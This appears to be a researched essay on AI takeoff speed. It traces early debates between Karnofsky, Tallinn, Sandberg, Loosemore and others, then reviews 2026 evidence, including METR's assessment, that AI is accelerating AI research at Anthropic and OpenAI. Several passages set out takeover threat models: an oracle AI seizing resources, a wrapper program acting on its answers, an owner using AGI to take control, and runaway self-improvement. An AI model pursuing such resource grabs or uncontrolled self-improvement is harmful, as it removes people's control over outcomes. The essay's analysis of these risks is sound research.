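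The sum also assumes that the research would work. Karnofsky compared the situation to a bomb that nobody present understands, with a bomb squad that might or might not be on its way. He doubted that people who knew so little could think of anything that would help the squad. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, joined the phone call and was more doubtful. He wasn't sure there was a bomb, and thought that if there was one, trying to defuse it could set it off. He also suspected that the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI might not apply to what happened.

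Tallinn replied that he put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, so he felt like someone with a terminal disease. Even if it was too early to build safety tools, he thought doing nothing would be much worse. Hanson, by contrast, said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and could use the resources elsewhere in the meantime. This advice suits a soft takeoff. In a hard takeoff, waiting might mean acting too late, though people could still gain some of that knowledge in the years before it starts.

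A small chance justifies research more easily than it justifies a halt. Goertzel pointed out that many people die every day and that advanced AGI could help save them. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 30 million more deaths. In the invented example, a delay that removed a tenth of the danger would save 4 million lives. However, human extinction would also prevent every later generation from living, so someone who counts those lives could favour a much longer delay, even at the same odds.

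### Karnofsky and the AI that only reports

In their emails after the call, Karnofsky questioned whether a fast takeoff had to be unsafe. He wrote that computers had surpassed people at arithmetic practically overnight without rewriting their own code. If researchers came to understand prediction as well as they understand arithmetic, they could write a program that was suddenly far better at it than people are.

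Karnofsky imagined a program that worked like Google Maps. The user would give it a goal, and the program would predict the results of each possible action from a fixed set of data. It would then display the best action but not carry it out, as Google Maps suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. He expected AGI to take this form because most software already worked this way, and because it would be useful and safe.

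Tallinn saw several ways for a program that answers questions to go wrong. A sufficiently powerful one might take over more and more of the planet's matter to compute its answer. Its developers might ask it how to improve its own code, and end up with the recursive takeoff they had avoided. Or someone might attach a simple program that repeatedly asked it for the best action and carried that action out. Tallinn's example was a program that kept asking which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

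Karnofsky thought sensible owners would be very reluctant to let such a program act for itself. AI companies have since been more willing to allow this than he expected. They now sell language models that run programs, browse the web and send messages on their users' behalf, and customers often buy them for that purpose.

He was more worried about the owner. A greedy person with the first such AGI could ask it for superweapons, and a week's head start might be enough to take control of the world. The AGI would need no goals of its own. Speed would still matter, but giving the AI good goals would no longer protect people, who would need laws or rivals close behind the owner.

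Karnofsky thought a different scenario was more likely, in which teams of people with more specialised AI would overtake the Institute's research long before AGI arrived. Tallinn gave less than a 10 percent chance that the first AGI would be of the reporting kind, have no side effects and never help to create another sort of AGI. After considering other evidence, he put the chance at probably less than 1 percent. They agreed they had found the main source of their disagreement, and published the exchange.

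### AGI first or uploading first?

In his December post, Sandberg also discussed whether people would be safer if whole brain emulation, or uploading, came before AGI. He proposed comparing the two orders using four probabilities. If AGI comes first, P1 is the chance of surviving its arrival and P2 is the chance of then surviving the arrival of uploading, so the chance of a happy ending is P1 × P2. If uploading comes first, P3 is the chance of surviving it and P4 is the chance of then surviving AGI, so the chance of a happy ending is P3 × P4.

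Sandberg gave no values, so the numbers in this table are invented.

| Order | First transition | Second transition | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI first | P1 = 0.70 | P2 = 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Uploading first, with little benefit for AGI safety | P3 = 0.85 | P4 = 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Uploading first, with more benefit for AGI safety | P3 = 0.85 | P4 = 0.85 | 0.72 |

Uploading is the safer first step in all three rows, because 0.85 is higher than 0.70. Uploading first is still slightly worse overall in the second row, because people then have to survive AGI as well. With these numbers, uploading first is better only if P4 is above about 0.78.

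Sandberg and his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, tended to think P2 would be high, because a friendly superintelligence could help people manage uploading. They didn't expect uploads to raise P4 much, because uploads would add a lot of brainpower to the world but wouldn't be superintelligent. Sandberg personally favoured speeding up uploading, but after a month of analysis he found the arguments that it would reduce the risk not much stronger than the arguments that it would increase it.

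The speed of takeoff also affects these numbers. Tallinn mentioned that uploaded scientists might use their superhuman abilities to develop AGI very quickly. Uploading could then soon lead to a hard takeoff, which would lower P4.

In the same post, Sandberg put the risk of a global disaster at 0.1 to 1 percent a year. This figure covered disasters in general and did not come from a forecast about AI. He based it mainly on nuclear war. By some estimates, the Cuban missile crisis had a one-in-three chance of ending in a nuclear exchange, and one such crisis in the 66 years since 1945 works out at about 0.5 percent a year. He thought wars, mass killings by governments and pandemics all seemed to add up to less than 1 percent.

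Sandberg also used Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far, and reported a 0.15 percent chance of nuclear war per year. The usual version of the rule divides the number of events plus one by the number of years plus two. With no nuclear wars in 66 years, that gives 1 in 68, or about 1.5 percent, so he may have misplaced a decimal point.

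### Are human motives safer than designed ones?

Six months earlier, Sandberg had sounded surer about uploading. Vaj (2011) started a thread on 14 June with an interview in which Bostrom said that steps in a doubtful direction should be small and careful. There, Sandberg wrote that most of his group's conclusions suggested a singularity driven by uploading would be more survivable than one driven by AI.

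Loosemore had come to the opposite view, that designers might be able to control an AGI's motives but nobody could control those of an unmodified human upload. He had held a similar position for years. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (Loosemore, 2005), he described an AI with a motivational system underneath its intelligence that determined what the AI felt compelled to do.

By 2011 Loosemore thought this motivation system could be as stable as a human's but leave out the parts responsible for selfishness and aggression. In *Safety of human-like motivation systems*, he argued that damage from a stray cosmic ray was about as likely to give the system a new, violent motive as to give a person a working third arm.

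On 17 June Sandberg answered that designers would have to predict that a motive was safe and then build it correctly, and that both would be hard. To predict safety, they would have to start from an incomplete list of good behaviour and find a motive that produced all of it without causing harm in situations nobody had thought of. To build the motive correctly, they would need employers who cared about safety despite competition, and programmers who made no serious mistakes.

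He agreed that human motives were messy and unreliable, but argued that people already knew a lot about them. He also expected uploads to improve slowly. Their owners could run them faster or make more copies, but a copied brain would be too tangled to make more intelligent easily. No single upload would be likely to dominate the rest, so police and markets could still restrain them. He wrote that we have good experience building complex societies "out of unfriendly humans".

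Loosemore could therefore be right about individuals, and a society of uploads could still be controllable. Sandberg relied on other uploads to restrain a dangerous one, so his argument depended on a soft takeoff. If one selfish upload ran a million times as fast as everybody else, Loosemore would have the better argument. Sandberg did worry that huge numbers of copies of the same person might act together.

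Yudkowsky had used a related argument in September 1999 against a list member called den Otter, who wanted to upload himself because he doubted that anyone could control an AI. Yudkowsky replied that if an upload could keep any of its motives while becoming superintelligent, designers could use the same pattern to build a reliably benevolent AI. Both plans do need motives that survive enormous changes, but an upload would start with known human motives, while the AI's designers would have to create good ones.

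### Bad soft takeoffs and good hard ones

A slower takeoff helps only if people use the extra time. In *Ben Goertzel* (2010), a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader pointed to political parties that care more about campaign funds than issues, and to companies that seek money without creating anything of value. Such problems persist even though many people can see them and have years to deal with them. The reader doubted that people who couldn't stop these organisations could stop an AI as clever as themselves.

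Competition can also do harm when no single AI is in charge. Sandberg warned that in a soft takeoff, rival groups might fight, or evolution might pull society into a bad state that it couldn't easily leave. Bostrom had completed an essay in 2004 on how evolution that looked like progress could end in a dystopia. For example, if firms that replaced every employee with software always outcompeted the rest, people could gradually lose their incomes and influence, even though nobody planned it.

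Trade might protect people for a while. Some readers of Goertzel's essay argued that even an AGI that was better at everything could gain by leaving some work to people, just as a surgeon who types quickly may still hire a typist. Others objected that a surgeon can't turn the typist into a second surgeon. An AGI that could turn people and their resources into something more useful to it would have little reason to trade. In a soft takeoff, courts and other AIs might protect people's property, but the reward for taking it would grow as the machines improved.

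A slow transition also leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. At Sandberg's rate of 0.1 to 1 percent a year, the chance of a global disaster during a twenty-year takeoff is 2 to 18 percent. A friendly superintelligence that arrived within a week might prevent most such disasters.

A hard takeoff magnifies the effect of the first AI's goals, whether they are good or bad. The Singularity Institute therefore did not object to speed itself. It wanted someone to build a Friendly AI first, because if that AI then had a hard takeoff, no rival with worse goals could catch up with it.

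Which kind of takeoff is safer depends on how likely the first AGI is to have the right goals from the start. Suppose, in another invented example, that this chance is 30 percent. In a hard takeoff, the chance of a good outcome is also 30 percent. In a soft takeoff, people may have an 80 percent chance of correcting bad goals in time, but there is a 10 percent chance that conflict ruins the outcome in either case. The chance of a good outcome is then about 77 percent. With these soft takeoff figures, a hard takeoff is safer only if the chance of getting the goals right the first time is above about 88 percent, and nobody in these exchanges claimed they could design goals that reliably.

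### How central was speed to the debate?

Several participants thought everything else in the debate depended on the speed of takeoff. In June 2011 Sandberg wrote that the possibility of a hard takeoff was the reason to worry about getting an AGI's motives exactly right. In December he called any way of finding out whether takeoffs would be hard or soft "very important", because the answer should guide other research and policy. Goertzel's plan to build and study early AGIs was reasonable if takeoff would be soft, but suicidal if it would be hard.

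Loosemore put more weight on motives than on speed, Hanson on competition, and Karnofsky on the owners of the first AGI. These concerns also partly involved speed, since each is harder to deal with when there is less time.

The participants in these exchanges closely tied the speed of takeoff to its danger. But the exchanges can't be used to estimate how much of the lists' traffic was about that connection, because some took place on blogs and in private emails rather than on extropy-chat, and most were about AI risk from the start. To measure the share, someone would have to count the messages on every subject in the archives.

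## Is AI now speeding up AI research?

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in California that tests AI models, studied Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mainly because its researchers used AI. The feedback loop that Good described in 1965 seems to have started, but it still depends on human researchers.

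### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves

Most of the other figures come from the AI companies, which choose what to measure and how. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's systems in May 2026. By November the company put the share at 90 percent, according to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026).

Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning roughly that Claude does the work from start to finish while people supervise. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that this share rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so any bias in the models' ratings would affect the result.

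OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" (Pogorelec 2026, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). By this it meant a system that can, with people directing it, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also said that its agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks, did three days' work for every day its human researchers worked (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). That figure measures the amount of work, not how much it contributed to better models.

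In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave more detail. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that would take four to eight. The "intern" still needed help with most of the longer tasks. These figures from OpenAI and TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* show that the results varied widely with the kind of work.

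| Kind of task | Estimated share that agents completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers learned to keep the hardest tasks for themselves, the agents' success rate would rise even without any improvement in the agents.

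The company also asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another had thought of the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

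This is only a handful of recollections, but it bears more directly on Good's argument than any count of code. A machine that quickly carries out people's ideas can speed up research only until coming up with ideas becomes the slowest part.

### Why more code doesn't mean proportionally faster research

We can infer little about speed from Claude's share of the code. A 90 percent share could mean that Anthropic's engineers wrote as much code as before and Claude wrote nine times that amount, so total output grew tenfold. It could also mean that the engineers wrote a tenth as much as before and Claude made up the difference, leaving total output unchanged.

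Even a real increase in code output does not necessarily speed up research by the same factor. Suppose a researcher spends half of each week writing code and half deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects.

On LessWrong, Thomas Kwa of METR and his readers discussed what this implies for code output. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, code output couldn't more than double either. A larger rise would mean that researchers were writing more code per project or trying ideas they would once have dropped. This would have some benefit, but perhaps wouldn't produce many more good ideas. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

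Asking researchers how much faster they work has its own problems. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and one person's productivity gain isn't the whole company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report.

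METR had good reason for caution. In a trial it published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers did their usual tasks, some randomly assigned to be done with AI and the rest without. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster, according to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but there is less reason to think that people have become better at judging their own speed.

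OpenAI took a less direct approach and asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff. If 60 percent of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, far less than 12 times. The question was hypothetical, the researchers worked for a different company, and some may have been reluctant to trade away their colleagues. But the gap shows how much estimates can depend on the way the question is asked.

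### Fast progress and accelerating progress

Progress can be very fast without accelerating, as in the growth equation when r is exactly 1. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, AI would soon be doing projects that take people months, but the doubling time would stay the same.

METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR had so few long tasks that the upper end of this estimate was over 20 hours. At an 80 percent success rate, the time horizon was only 27 minutes.

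In January 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Progress had accelerated, but the change began when AI could still do very little research, so something else, such as new training methods, must have caused much of it. According to Epoch AI, the best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index also rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Since September 2024 they have risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year.

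METR's time horizons can't easily show whether progress has accelerated again. By May 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos had reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements beyond that unreliable with its current tasks. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in November OpenAI proposed tracking how well successive models predict text after pretraining. This wouldn't require harder tasks, but a model that predicts text better isn't necessarily a better researcher.

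### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. The data included staffing, computing budgets, spending on agents and test scores for unreleased models. METR also interviewed about 15 employees.

The blogger thezvi quotes its main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence, METR settled on a factor of about 2, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

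METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have helped start it but couldn't explain why it lasted. Progress sped up around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which is consistent with AI being a cause. METR's best guess, which it considered very uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

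Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact its confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

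METR's judgment is more credible than the company's own because METR is independent. It takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But METR's researchers disagreed on some points, and the public has to trust them on the rest.

### Other ways to read the scores

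The philosopher Toby Ord questioned the part of the evidence that METR did publish. He pointed out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in scores. For example, if scores normally rise 15 points a year and one big training run adds another 10, the total for that year is 25 points, but the underlying pace is still 15. Allowing for such a jump, Ord got an acceleration of 1.4 times instead of 1.9.

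A LessWrong user had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump with Mythos fits the scores well if the trend after it is also about 1.63 times as steep as the trend before (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's own results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic may just have been catching up with its rivals. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

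These readings differ more on how large the acceleration is than on whether it exists. METR reran the analysis with different tests and different sets of models, and almost every version gave a figure near 2. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris pointed out that the scores weren't METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of efficiency and capability returns came up earlier, used public data to compare companies, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

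A harder problem is that the index uses tasks whose answers are easy to check. Research also requires people to choose good questions and notice misleading results, and nobody knows whether AI has sped up that work as much.

### Has Anthropic's pace doubled because of AI?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress meets this threshold if AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup.

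In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, still found no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI, but estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave about 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

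On 10 November the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a system card dated 9 November says Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Both statements can be true, because the system card covers a single model, while the statement to investors covers the company's overall progress and expected future models.

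The company had reasons both to overstate and to understate its progress. It was about to sell shares, and investors might like to hear that its AI was improving quickly. But it had promised much stronger security and monitoring by the time it reached the threshold, so admitting that it had reached it would be expensive.

### How much faster must the researchers be working?

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger boost to researchers. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If each normally provides half of the progress and only the methods speed up, researchers must find improvements three times as fast to double the total.

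Research requires computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when discovery speeds up. Cotra therefore guesses that AI has made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, close to the twelvefold gain they reported.

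The match is less impressive than it looks because the result depends heavily on the inputs. If the same calculation uses Ord's figure of 1.4, researchers need to find improvements only 1.8 times as fast, which takes about three times as much labour. If AI caused only part of the acceleration, the boost would be smaller still.

Even the larger estimate may be too small for a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this requires productivity to rise by at least 15 percent for each point on the Epoch index. On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic's scores were recently rising about 29 points a year. A tenfold productivity gain over 29 points works out to about 8 percent a point. This comparison is rough, because Anthropic's index may not use the same scale as Epoch's, but it provides no evidence that the acceleration has become self-sustaining.

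### How the record compares with the claims of 2010

So far, progress has needed enormous resources, as the gradualists expected. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November filing listed $900.9 billion in commitments, almost all for computing and infrastructure, with about $71 billion due within a year. This is very different from Yudkowsky's "brain in a box in a basement". Large teams of researchers still run the work, and METR was told that AI contributed mainly as an assistant.

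AI companies also sold weaker models long before they had strong ones, as Christiano expected. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. World output has shown no comparable change. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, well under a thousandth of world output. Under Christiano's test, we can't yet say whether the takeoff will be slow or fast.

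METR's result counts against one argument from the old debates. Hanson and Sullivan had pointed out that computers helped engineers design better computers for decades without any acceleration. If METR is right, AI has now noticeably sped up AI research in a single year. METR also saw no sign that a lack of computing, data or new methods would stop progress within the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

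The main claim about hard takeoff remains untested because it concerns what happens after AI can do all of the research. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that no system disclosed by October 2026 sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in late November that AI still couldn't build a successor without people but might be able to soon.

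The work left to people limits the overall speed of research until AI takes over the last of it. Progress could therefore look gradual in the years before full automation, whether Yudkowsky or Hanson was right.

### Current forecasts of takeoff speed

METR's report led many people to expect AI to automate its own research sooner, which is different from expecting a faster takeoff afterwards. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he now expects full automation much sooner than he did, but has become only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating.

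He divides the feedback loop into three steps. In the first, better AI supplies more research labour, and he thinks the recent evidence makes this step look much stronger. In the second, the extra labour increases total research effort, despite limited computing power for experiments. Anthropic's doubling counts against the view that computing power had already become a strict limit, but computing power could still become one later. In the third, the added effort produces better AI, and he sees only slight evidence of a stronger effect here.

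Davidson concludes that whether progress keeps accelerating "could go either way". Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. Ten years of progress at the old rate would then take three to five years, which would be a soft takeoff by the definition in LessWrong's wiki.

Cotra describes a much faster possibility, in which the acceleration compounds and a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Rodriguez gives an example in which Anthropic makes two years of progress in one year, then another two years' worth in six months, again in three months, and again in six weeks. That adds up to eight years of progress in less than two. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation used the same arithmetic. Rodriguez's example is no firmer than that calculation, since we can't infer from one change of pace whether the pace will keep changing.

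Shlegeris puts the chance that companies build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. AI can't yet do all of AI research, so if that happened, the step from fully automated research to superintelligence would take months, which counts as a hard takeoff. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a much smaller speed-up in 2026, said the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. Benjamin Todd extrapolates that Claude could do nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027, but he doesn't predict from this what would happen next.

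Others think the danger of a runaway loop is exaggerated. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee speaking only for himself distinguishes strong recursion from weak recursion, in which a technology is an important input into making more of itself. He says people have long used AI to improve AI, which is different from giving AI control of the process. He also cites sceptics who argue that Anthropic's progress seems to depend on computing spending, which is growing even faster.

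That objection is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because agents need chips too. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and the heaviest users used more than $23,000 worth. So a company may be getting much of its extra research labour by using more computing power. If so, the pace of its research will depend partly on how quickly it can buy more.

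Companies and governments could also slow the loop on purpose. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting it work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical account of his November essay. With a 90-day wait, ten generations of models would take at least 900 days, or about two and a half years, however quickly each one could design the next. Companies that the law didn't cover would not have to wait, and Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.
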